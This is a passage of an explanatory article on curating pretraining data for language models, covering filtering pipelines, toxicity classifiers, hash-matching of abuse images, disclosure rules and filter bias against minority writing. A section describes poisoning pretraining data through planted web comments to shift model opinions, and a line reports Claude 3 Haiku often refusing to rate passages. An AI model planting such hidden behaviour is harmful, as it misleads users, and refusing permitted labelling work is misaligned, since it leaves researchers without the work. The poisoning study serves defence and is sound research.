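# Curating training data: removing hateful and hazardous content and adding domain-specific material

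## What training-data curation is and where it acts

Training-data curation means choosing the text a language model learns from. A language model is a program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their knowledge from documents that developers gathered beforehand. Developers remove spam, pornography, hate speech, and sometimes technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They also seek out material that makes up only a small part of the open web, such as medical papers, court decisions and program code. Developers do most of this work before they have a model to test.

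### From raw text to an assistant

The collection of text is the corpus. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and charges a penalty, which is large if the model had given that token a low probability. The average penalty over a text of T tokens is the loss:

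loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all tokens before t)

The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gave it a probability of one in a thousand. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model learns from the text without anyone writing rules of grammar or chemistry into the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model builds its own internal representations of patterns in the data.

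The training loss measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true, decent or safe. Unless someone intervenes, the model therefore learns from everything in the corpus. It lowers its loss on an abusive forum thread by getting better at predicting abuse, and on a laboratory protocol by getting better at predicting its next step.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of the stages. It documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data and code along with the models. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training was much shorter, at 100 billion tokens, and used more mathematics, code and question-answering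 data. The team then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion tokens so that it could handle long documents. Post-training, which turned the model into an assistant, began with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower dataset, in this case example answers and worked reasoning. The team then trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. Training the base model took over 90% of the computing.

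A hospital group or a bank that cannot afford all this may take a finished model and continue its next-token training on text from its own field, which is called continued pretraining. Curation is possible at each of these stages, but most of the text is used in pretraining.

### One web page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a hospital publishes a web page about safe doses of a painkiller. To reach Olmo 3's training data, the page would first have to be in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started from 104 of the archive's snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. If the archive's crawler never visited the hospital's site, the page is missing before anyone decides whether to keep it.

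Next, software strips away the page's formatting code and keeps the text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the newest large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), says that common open-source extraction tools often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so the company wrote its own. A dosing formula could therefore disappear during extraction, even if no filter removes it.

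The Olmo 3 pipeline then applies checks that take little compute. It removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It also discards documents that are too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or stuffed with spam phrases. A small classifier identifies each document's language, and only English documents are kept. About 15% of the documents, or 38.8 billion, pass these checks.

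Deduplication removed most of what was left. Exact copies made up 67% of it, and near-copies made up 23% of the remainder. If several clinics had posted the same dosage leaflet under different headers, for example, the pipeline would keep only the most recently crawled version. A last pass deleted long passages that recur across pages, mostly boilerplate, and left 9.7 billion documents.

Two classifiers then label each remaining page. One assigns it to one of 24 topics. The other scores its quality by how closely it resembles a set of plain-language explanations from an internet forum and conversations with chat assistants. The hospital page would probably score well, but a terse table of doses might not.

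Content filters target material because it is objectionable or dangerous, and many pipelines do little of this filtering. Olmo 3's pipeline for ordinary web pages starts with a blocklist that covers adult sites. The team filtered its separately collected academic PDFs more carefully for personal information, considering the type of document as well as its contents. A conference paper may state where its author works, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. Reflection AI filtered sexual and similar content from Beam's corpus and removed sensitive personal data, but deferred detection tailored to individual harms until future models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining relies on simple rules about web addresses and explicit profanity, which catch only a small amount of harmful text.

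Mixing comes last, and the page can still be dropped or repeated at this stage. In one schedule that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate, the bottom 40% of a topic's pages by quality are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. The team also chose how much each topic and source should contribute. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to predict test results from the mixture, and searched for the best blend that the supply of text allowed. The chosen blend had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. A collection of mathematical web pages that made up under 0.4% of the available tokens became 2.6% of the training mix, mostly through repetition.

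### Taking out and putting in

Negative curation means removing unwanted material from the training data or neutralising it. In the hospital page example, this happens at the blocklist, the rules, the quality cut and the content filter. Positive curation means adding selected material, or raising its share, so that the model learns more from it. Developers do this when they collect new sources, such as the 238 million academic PDFs that the Olmo 3 team crawled, and when they repeat good pages during mixing. They also do it in mid-training and continued pretraining.

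The two interfere with each other, because a filter written for ordinary prose rejects technical writing as low quality. When Reflection AI tested a widely used set of quality rules on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group, roughly 1.8 trillion in total. The company therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for each subject.

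| Subject of the web pages | Tokens at the start (trillions) | After removing near-copies | After rule-based filters | After quality classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none applied) | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English text | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |

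A mathematical page was therefore about five times as likely to be kept, token for token, as a page of general English. This leniency is a form of curation that has the same effect as collecting more mathematics.

Filters also differ in whether they specify the text to remove and keep the rest, or specify the text to keep and remove the rest. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind, such as a list of obscene words, "negatively-defined" and the second kind "positively-defined". A classifier that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia is positively defined, even though it only removes text from the dataset.

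Negatively-defined and positively-defined filters make different mistakes. A negatively-defined filter misses what its makers did not anticipate, such as new slang, a coded insult, or a hazardous method described in bland terms. A positively-defined filter discards good text that looks unfamiliar. Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical papers, academic writing and code all scored low on a quality measure of this kind. A quality filter also cannot replace a content filter. Pages that their classifier rated high and low in quality hardly differed in profanity or toxicity. Toxicity covers rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, and in practice means whatever a given classifier scores as toxic. Books were among the best-written material in the collection and also the most toxic.

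### Knowledge, recognition and tendency

Curation can change what a model knows, what it can recognise and what it tends to do. People often call all three "safety", which causes much of the confusion about whether filtering works.

Knowledge is information that the model can reproduce or apply, such as which reagent a procedure requires. Researchers measure it with exams. Recognition is the ability to tell what kind of text something is, for instance that a remark is a slur even though it contains no rude word. Content moderators need a model that is good at this, and researchers measure it by counting how many labelled examples the model judges correctly. Tendency is what the model does when it has a choice, such as whether it continues a nasty conversation in the same tone or helps with a request that it should refuse. Researchers measure it as a rate, such as the share of outputs that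 a classifier flags or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

A model can know a great deal and still tend to refuse harmful requests. Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly in a demanding test of laboratory biology, where 33% already exceeds the median expert's score, and it refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own safety tests. Neither figure could be worked out from the other. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, holds that knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them, while a high refusal rate understates it if the few harmful answers the model does give are usable. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, and finds that their inclination to misuse them is largely independent of general capability.

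Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. Longpre and colleagues measured the two separately and found both effects in their models. This makes sense, because examples of abuse teach a model both what abuse looks like and how to produce it.

Post-training is very good at changing a model's tendencies, but it may not remove knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites 2024 work by Jain and colleagues, who argued that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper that suppresses capabilities without removing them. If so, anyone who can retrain an open-weight model may be able to restore those capabilities. Filtering the pretraining data is appealing because users cannot persuade a model to reveal information it never learned.

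That argument applies to knowledge but not to tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for biological threats, found that filtering was a durable defense against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model cannot easily work out a detailed technical procedure from general text but needs very little training to become rude or obedient. Some developers still hope to shape tendencies through pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats this as a related but separate project. Its examples include using fewer stories about misbehaving AI, which a model might imitate, and removing descriptions of the tests researchers use to catch deception.

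### Why a clean test is expensive

The direct way to find out what a filter does is to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. Everything else stays the same, including the design, the length of training and the later fine-tuning, so any systematic difference between the models must come from the data. Comparing existing models does not work because they differ in too many ways.

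Comparing even a properly matched pair of models can be misleading. A filter changes the amount of text as well as the kind, so a model may do worse simply because it had less to learn from. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the documents, and for some corpora the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy. With that much variation, an apparent one-point drop from filtering may be due to chance.

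Training a large model twice, with and without a blocklist, is usually too expensive a way to evaluate the blocklist. Training Olmo 3's larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (weights), took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Longpre and colleagues instead trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on data altered in one respect. By their account, it was the largest publicly documented study of its kind in 2023, but they still had to choose their experiments in advance and run each one only once.

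So developers test training data on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones, which they often do. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora and found that the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at one billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious weakness in using small models to compare training data. Researchers usually train all the small models with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. But the best settings depend on the data, and a slight change in the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step, was enough to reverse the ranking of two corpora. One part of a training step's effect on the test loss grows in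 proportion to the learning rate and reflects how well the training text matches the test text. Another part grows with the square of the rate and depends on the curvature of the loss. At ordinary rates, the second part can outweigh the first. At a very low rate, the first part dominates, and the rankings from a model of 125 million parameters then agreed almost perfectly with those from a carefully tuned model of one billion (a rank correlation above 0.95). Lowering the rate is an easy fix, but one billion parameters is still tiny next to Beam's 501 billion, of which 23 billion are active for any given token.

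Reflection AI instead tests each change to the data on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and adopts the change only if the benefit persists as the models get larger. In tests on English web text sorted into twenty quality tiers, larger models did better with a looser cutoff. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest test models on the top six. The company used the top nine for the real run, so relying on small models alone would have led it to filter out far too much text.

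Small models are particularly poor for testing whether filtering removes dangerous knowledge. They score near chance on hard exams with or without the filter, because they never learned the material it would remove. Experiments on hazardous biology need models large enough to learn some of it from unfiltered data, so the evidence comes from fewer, more expensive training runs, such as those for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*.

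## Finding hateful, profane and illegal material in a corpus

To remove hateful or illegal material, developers first have to find it in collections far too large for anyone to read. Checking documents against a blocklist takes the least compute, running a small classifier takes more, and having a large language model read every page takes the most. All of these methods miss some material and remove some text by mistake. Because harmful text is rare, even a good filter can discard more harmless documents than harmful ones.

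### Lists of words and web addresses

The best-known word filter was used to build C4, a web corpus that Google researchers created to train their model T5. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), they removed every document that contained even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". This rule also removes pages that discuss an insult or use the same word innocently. In one dataset of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times, and it always meant a dog or another female animal.

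The rule for ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, was softer. It removed pages on which words associated with pornographic spam made up a high proportion of the text, so a page could use such a word once and stay in. Neither rule catches a threat or a racist argument written in ordinary vocabulary.

Filtering by a list of web addresses takes even less computation, because the software does not have to read the page. FineWeb, a large public web corpus, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 both exclude pages from listed sites. This works fairly well for pornography, much of which is on dedicated sites, though blocking it this way also removes writing by and about some minorities. The method does little about abuse in the comments of a local newspaper, and it misses new sites until someone adds them to the list.

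### Matching known illegal images

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so a developer cannot collect examples to train a filter. Organisations with legal permission to handle the images, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, compute a hash of each one, a short code derived from the file, and share the hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The developer hashes every image in the corpus and removes those that match. False alarms are rare, but the method finds only images that somebody has already reported and catalogued.

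LAION-5B is the best-known case of a dataset released without adequate matching. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries were suspected child sexual abuse material and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. Fewer than one link in two million was removed, a proportion too small for a random spot check to detect. The re-release did not affect copies of the original that people had already downloaded.

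Detecting new images requires a classifier, which judges a picture by its content. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's safety documents, lists a model card for one such classifier.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier learns from examples that people, or another model, have labelled. The makers of Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, used simple text classifiers trained on the labels "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). In the simplest design, each word or short phrase adds to or subtracts from a running total z, and a formula squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

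score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. During training, an algorithm adjusts each word's contribution until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. Larger classifiers replace the sum with a neural network that accounts for word order and context, but they also output a score.

The developer picks a threshold and removes every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text. The best threshold depends on the classifier, because each one spreads its scores differently. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested existing tools on web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining* and found that the best threshold was 0.4 for one tool and 0.05 for another. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a reported threshold unless the developer also names the classifier.

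The tool with the 0.4 threshold was the Perspective API, for years the standard measure of toxicity in language model research. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score is meant to estimate what share of readers would see a comment that way, not how severe it is. A score of 0.8 corresponds to about eight readers in ten. Jigsaw recommended that researchers studying harassment try thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

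Those recommendations were for comments, and a web page is much longer. Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces, scored every piece and kept the highest score. Even at the lower threshold of 0.4, Perspective detected only 51% of the pages that human experts judged toxic. It was also not designed to detect several of the harms in the test, such as medical misinformation or instructions for fraud.

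Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. It attributes the shutdown to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to a replacement. After the shutdown, researchers will not be able to rerun older experiments that used Perspective to filter data or score models, including those of Longpre and colleagues.

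### Why good filters remove so much harmless text

Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches. Precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. A filter can have high recall, remove only a small share of harmless documents and still have low precision.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are hateful. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate removes 90% of the hateful documents and 2% of the harmless ones.

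| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All documents | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the removed documents were harmless. The reason is that the 2% applies to a group 99 times as large as the hateful one. If p is the share of hateful documents, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

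precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same filter would have a precision of 83% on a corpus that is 10% hateful. A filter tested on a balanced set of examples can therefore look far more precise than it is on the open web. To reach 90% precision on the original corpus, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

Low precision may still be acceptable. The filter in the example reduced the hateful share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1% but also removed 2% of the harmless text. A developer with trillions of tokens of general web text can spare that much. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project on making models safer from the first stage of training, deliberately favours recall by running two classification methods and keeping the higher score. The same choice would do more damage to a collection of a few thousand medical documents or of old books, especially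 if the filter wrongly removed mostly one kind of writing.

### Large models as labellers

Pages that offer suicide-prevention advice share many words with pages that encourage suicide. A capable language model can usually tell them apart, but running one on billions of pages is slow. Several teams therefore have a large model label a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict those labels.

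Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft sorted English web pages into three classes, instead of the usual two, based on how they treat five areas of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Safe pages have nothing to do with any of these harms, Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, and Toxic pages promote it or give instructions. For example, an encyclopedia's history of riots is Topical, and a page that incites racial hatred is Toxic.

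The team wrote these definitions into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its answers with those of two experts on 491 pages. GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages with 87% precision. The prompt worked less well with other models. Google's Gemini 2 Flash caught 55%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording on GPT-4o, so anyone who reuses such a prompt with a cheaper model has to test it again.

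They then had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three sources: Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered; C4; and FineWeb.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
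| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 has about half the toxic share of Common Crawl, and most of the difference is sexual content. Hate and violence are slightly more common in C4 than in the raw crawl, as one would expect from a word list, which catches pornographic vocabulary but misses hateful arguments. However, the comparison is not controlled. The Common Crawl sample contained more shopping pages, which the quality filters of the other two corpora tend to remove, and removing them increases the share of everything else. This probably also explains much of the rise in Topical pages. The self-inflicted harm category includes extreme dieting as well as suicide, so its figures also need careful interpretation.

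All these percentages are based on GPT-4o's judgments. The 491 test pages contained a lot of harmful and borderline material, so the 87% precision measured on them may not hold for a random sample of the web. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point in the table are too small to support strong conclusions.

The small classifier that came out of this work is HarmFormer. It has 149 million parameters, can take in 1,024 tokens of a page, and gives a separate Safe, Topical or Toxic verdict for each of the five harms. The team trained it on about 253,000 of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Its overall F1 score for toxic pages was 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number and is high only if both are high. By type of harm, the results were very uneven:

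| Toxic pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

HarmFormer is thus good at finding pornography but poor at finding hate, which many people would want such a filter to catch. It missed more than half of the pages that GPT-4o had marked as toxic for hate or violence. Most of its false alarms were news reports that quoted hateful statements or described violent events without endorsing them. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which itself caught only 61% of the hateful or violent pages that the experts identified. On a separate set of 1,680 sentences from OpenAI, used to test moderation tools, HarmFormer caught 84% of the toxic ones with a precision of 64%, but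 nothing in that set is as long as a web page.

### Old books and newspapers

Classifiers trained on today's web do badly on older text. Arnett and colleagues worked with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain material, much of it from the 18th and 19th centuries. Scanning software had introduced errors into many of the texts, and attitudes that now count as bigoted were often stated in respectable prose. An existing toxicity classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". The supply of digitised historical text is also limited, so each false positive matters more than it would in web data.

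The team built Toxic Commons, a dataset of two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, and a small classifier called Celadon. Meta's Llama 3.1 rated each passage from 0 to 3 on five scales, one for violence and four for discrimination based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A 0 means the text promotes no bias or violence, even if it mentions them, and a 3 means open incitement or hatred. The team trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these ratings.

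The choice of labelling model affected the labels. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku often refused to rate a passage and gave the top score too readily, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated passages lower than people did. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings, but only 15 passages had human ratings. That is enough to rule out a plainly unsuitable model but too few to estimate an error rate, let alone one for each language. Arnett and colleagues say they could not afford more human checking, and note that it exposes the checkers to upsetting text.

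Celadon's results also show that a classifier's accuracy can be high simply because the material it looks for is rare. Celadon gave the same rating as Llama 98.5% of the time on discrimination by disability, but about 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 on that scale, so a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well. The team therefore also reported an accuracy weighted to account for the rare higher scores, which was between 70% and 75% on all five scales.

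Celadon's main advantage is speed. Llama took 3.4 hours to rate 100,000 passages on one high-end chip, and Celadon took 5 minutes. If web documents took as long as these passages, a Llama-sized model would need about 330,000 chip-hours to label the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication in Olmo 3's pipeline. That is roughly a quarter of the computing used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. A classifier as fast as Celadon would need about 8,000 chip-hours. Celadon would be a poor choice for web documents, however, because *Common Corpus* (2025), the paper on the full collection, warns that the classifier may not work on web text without adaptation.

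The team added up Celadon's five scores, left passages with low totals untouched, and passed the rest to a large model for a content warning or a rewrite. The large model could also judge a passage non-toxic. With this arrangement, the large model in the worked example above would read 28,800 documents instead of a million. It could restore many of the 19,800 harmless ones, but the 1,000 hateful documents that the first filter missed would never reach it. The first stage therefore needs high recall more than high precision.

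### Text that someone has planted

Some people may put text on the web to influence the models that learn from it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this text would get through data processing if it were left in the public comments of other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the comments on archived pages and ran the results through the published processing steps for Olmo 3's data.

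A page picked at random from the crawl had an estimated chance of about 0.13% of carrying planted text into the finished corpus. Most pages have no comment section, and the filters remove most of those that do. But the filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often than the pages with their original comments, with about 5.5% of the former surviving compared with 7.2% of the latter. The rules and quality scores apply to a whole page, so a comment is kept or removed along with the article above it.

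Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the same corpus. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's reach, since it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. Still, earlier research found that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, so a small share could matter. When Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, planted opinions clearly shifted what the base models favoured. Fine-tuning the models into assistants removed most of the effect in the larger ones.

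The study covers one public pipeline, and companies' private pipelines may do better or worse. It suggests defences such as separating comments from the main text before filtering, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. A hate-speech classifier would not help much, because a planted claim about a product or company can be politely worded.

### What developers disclose

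The large AI companies say they combine several of these methods. OpenAI (2025) starts its pipeline by excluding websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company also combines its Moderation API, a classifier service it offers to other developers, with further safety classifiers to help keep out harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. The system card for an older model, GPT-4o, was more specific about the targets, naming hateful content, violence and weapons-related information. OpenAI also explained there that most effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

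The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the authorities have been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on removing illegal content, but expressly does not require details of a company's internal practices. Providers' answers are correspondingly brief. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

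*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content in January 2026, none from a major developer. By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website from the same Dublin research group, had found 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary and had none. The group gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. Pleias, the small French company behind Celadon, received the top grade in both categories for one of its summaries. The grades cover each summary as a whole, so they don't measure the quality of a developer's filters.

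In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a threshold, a recall or false-positive rate, or the amount of text removed. They also do not say how accuracy varies between languages or types of harm, a variation that meant HarmFormer caught 88% of toxic pages in one case and 44% in another. Without the companies' figures, an outsider cannot work out how much hateful text remains in the training data or how much harmless text was removed.

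## Whose writing the filters remove

The harmless text that filters remove by mistake comes disproportionately from certain writers and subjects. Word lists and many classifiers rely mainly on vocabulary, and people who are often the target of abuse use some of the same words as their abusers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, illustrate this with two sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. A list that matches the word "queer" removes both the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights". When HateCheck's makers tested four detectors in 2021 on harmless uses of slurs that a group has reclaimed, the detectors classified only about 18 to 40% correctly. The same detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their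 training data contained plenty of it.

### How a group's name comes to count against a text

A classifier learns to flag such words from labelled examples, whereas somebody has to add them to a word list. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the problem to two features of those examples. People direct many insults at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a large share of toxic comments. The workers who label the comments are also often unfamiliar with African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar ("he be driving" means that he drives habitually), and mistake it for rudeness. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect.

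Suppose 10% of the comments in a classifier's training set are labeled "toxic", but 30% of those containing the word "Muslim" are. The simple classifier described earlier adds up a contribution from each word to get a total, z. A 10% chance of being toxic corresponds to a z of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and a 30% chance to ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. If nothing else in those comments explains the difference, training gives the word a contribution of about +1.35. A harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.27 then scores 0.59 because it mentions Muslims, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

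Larger models can use context, but this has not solved the problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual models, on harmful sentences and harmless sentences that resembled them in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Pretraining filters are usually smaller and simpler than the best of these systems, so they are unlikely to do better.

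### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published C4 with and without its word filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (under 8%), but those documents held 21% of the tokens. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

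The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 documents that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these removals were therefore of offensive or sexual documents, as intended, but the filter also removed pages about same-sex marriage.

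Dodge and colleagues labelled documents by dialect, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to link words with populations. The word filter removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

Later work casts doubt on the exact figures. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked 1,054 texts that the same program had picked out of C4. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program had chosen with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those chosen with over 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, and the rate for writing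 by actual speakers is unknown. The bias is probably real, because all of the dialect's features were rarer after filtering, as measured by a separate program that detects grammatical constructions.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove text labelled as African American English than text labelled as white mainstream English. They selected texts that the same program had labelled with at least 80% confidence. Native speakers had confirmed the fewest of its labels in that range, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms rather than the dialect. In a second test, with more reliable samples of the dialect, most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. About 12% of the documents that the program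 labelled as African American English in the filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, and some of the others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, handles minority language after being detoxified in four ways. One method was further training on comments labelled non-toxic, which is close to filtering the data, and the other three steered or selected the model's output. One of the steering methods raised the loss by about 1 bit per token on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by about 2 bits on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. The detoxified models were less toxic than the original but drifted off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. These numbers do not apply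 to a current model trained on filtered text, since GPT-2 is old and only one of the four methods resembles data filtering. But many data filters learn from the same kind of biased labels that caused the effect.

### Who disappears from a web crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and the datasets behind them. They found eight approaches to excluding harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses and resemblance to trusted sources. Developers documented their work fairly openly around 2021, but then went back to disclosing little. For example, the survey found no mention of such filtering in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most developers that did filter did not release the scripts needed to reproduce the filtering.

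The two researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and matched them to a database that lists the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

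| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
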